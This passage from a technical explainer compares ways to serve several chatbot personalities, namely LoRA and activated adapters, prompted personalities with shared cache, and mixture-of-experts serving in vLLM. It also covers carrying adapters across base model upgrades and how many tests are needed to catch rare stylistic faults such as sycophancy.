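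Activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank, because they can't change how the model represents the earlier text. The speed tests used rank 32 for them and rank 8 for ordinary LoRA. Greenewald and colleagues trained activated adapters with supervised examples and did not try reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how well these adapters learn a style from rewards.

### Personalities made from prompts

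A prompted personality adds input tokens, but the server can process them once and reuse the result for every user who selects that personality. On Qwen3-1.7B, each token takes about 0.115 MB of cache, so a 300-token description takes 34 MB, almost exactly as much as a rank-16 adapter.

The system prompt should put the instructions common to every personality before the description of the style, because vLLM reuses a block of the key-value cache only if all the text before it is the same. If the common part is 2,048 tokens long, its cache takes 235 MB. Prompted personalities can all share that cache, but ordinary adapters can't, because each one produces its own keys and values.

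| Eight personalities plus the default | Common prompt | Individual parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts of 300 tokens | 235 MB, stored once | 8 × 34 MB | 0.5 GB |
| Rank-16 adapters | 9 × 235 MB | 8 × 35 MB | 2.4 GB |

This calculation assumes that the server keeps every version in memory. If the server activated the adapters only after the common prompt, they could also share that prompt's cache.

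Changing a prompted personality mid-chat also takes extra computation. A new description near the start affects how the model processes everything after it, so the server has to process the conversation again, as it does when an adapter changes. Putting the description after the conversation would avoid this, but the developer would have to check that the model still follows it.

### Mixture-of-experts models

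Many large models replace each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This design makes adapters harder to serve. Robinson, Saupe and colleagues report in *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* that an adapter adds four small matrix operations to every expert, and that the server has to sort tokens by expert and by adapter at once. The serving software, vLLM, had no GPU program that could do both.

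Robinson and colleagues' first version for GPT-OSS 20B took ten times as long as the base model to produce the first token, mostly because the software recompiled the program for every new input length. After they fixed this and made other improvements, the wait was 87% shorter and output was more than five times as fast, with eight adapters loaded. With further tuning for Amazon's services, the system produced the first token in 124 milliseconds and generated 171 tokens per second. They don't give the base model's speed in the same test, so the remaining overhead is unclear.

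Learning is also harder, because the experts have to divide up the adapter's parameters. *ACE* (2026) gives the rank available to each expert as

rank per expert = parameter budget / [number of experts × (input size + output size)]

A parameter budget that allows rank 64 for one matrix allows only rank 2 for each of 32 experts. *HELLoRA* (2026) concentrates the budget by counting how often a task uses each expert and adapting only the most used. For a personality, the developer should count expert use in conversations in that style, because a playful chat and a coding task may use different experts.

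These adapters also come in two file formats. If a developer allows both on one vLLM server and labels an adapter with the wrong format, the server loads it without an error and produces garbage. Running a test prompt for each personality after every deployment would catch this.

### Replacing the base model

Each adapter is tied to one version of the base model, so it has to be retrained or converted when that model changes. Apple changed the model on its devices at least three times in the year to June 2026, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, a developer with eight adapters would have to retrain or convert each one at least three times a year, for a total of at least 24 updates.

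Copying old adapters to a new model is unreliable even when they fit. Chen and colleagues trained adapters to predict how 19 people would tag films, then replaced Qwen3-4B with a refreshed version of the same size and structure. The adapters loaded normally, but average accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the new model got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. Old adapters couldn't load after the move from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, because the number of layers, the type of most attention layers and the vocabulary had changed.

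Their system, Heirloom, transfers the behaviour instead of the weights:

1. The old model, with its adapter on, answers a set of stored requests, and the phone records the probability it gives each possible tag.
2. The phone unloads the old model.
3. A new adapter trains on the new model to reproduce those probabilities.

Across three upgrades, Heirloom's accuracy on film tags was within 1.7 points of retraining with the users' original tags. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the transfer took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery, while retraining took 10 minutes and used about 5%. Heirloom's advantage is that the phone doesn't have to keep the user's choices.

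A company that trains its own personalities can keep the training data, and should usually get better results from retraining than from transferring an adapter. A transfer preserves the old model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so transferring a Nerdy adapter would probably carry over the goblins, while retraining with a corrected reward would not. Retraining also scored higher than Heirloom after both upgrades in the test closest to writing style, in which models wrote headlines in the manner of particular journalists.

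Prompted personalities need no retraining when the base model changes, but the same description may produce different behavior in the new model, so they need testing again, as adapters do.

### Counting the tests

A menu with a default personality and six alternatives needs seven sets of tests. If the personalities share weights and a developer corrects one, the developer has to repeat all seven sets, because the correction can change any of the personalities. If each personality has a separate adapter, the developer has to retest only the corrected personality and confirm that the base model's output is unchanged.

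Other settings multiply the combinations. ChatGPT's four characteristics have three levels each, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports, so there are

7 styles × 3⁴ = 567 combinations

Custom instructions and saved memories also affect the reply, which adds to the combinations to test. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, changing a characteristic affects the current chat as well as new ones, so some faults may appear only after a switch. Even a single switch from one of the seven styles to another can happen in 42 ways.

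Detecting rare habits also requires large samples. In the toy model's first example, a tic rose from 0.1% to 0.27% of default replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 10,000 replies from before training and 10,000 from after. Doing this for all 567 combinations would take more than 11 million replies. Counting words in them is cheap, but generating them is expensive, and so is having a model judge each one for honesty.

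Testers can skip most of these combinations if faults come from one setting or from two settings interacting. A set of 21 well-chosen combinations includes every possible pair of settings, such as Cynical with low warmth, or high enthusiasm with many emoji. Testing each combination with 10,000 replies before and 10,000 after takes 420,000 replies in total. These tests could miss a fault that needs three particular settings.

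Tests in one context can sometimes replace tests in another. Mukherjee and colleagues found a relationship between trained and untrained topics that also predicted results for models they had left out when fitting it. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. If personalities behave like topics, which nobody has tested, a developer could safely drop more of the tests for sycophancy than for unsafe advice.
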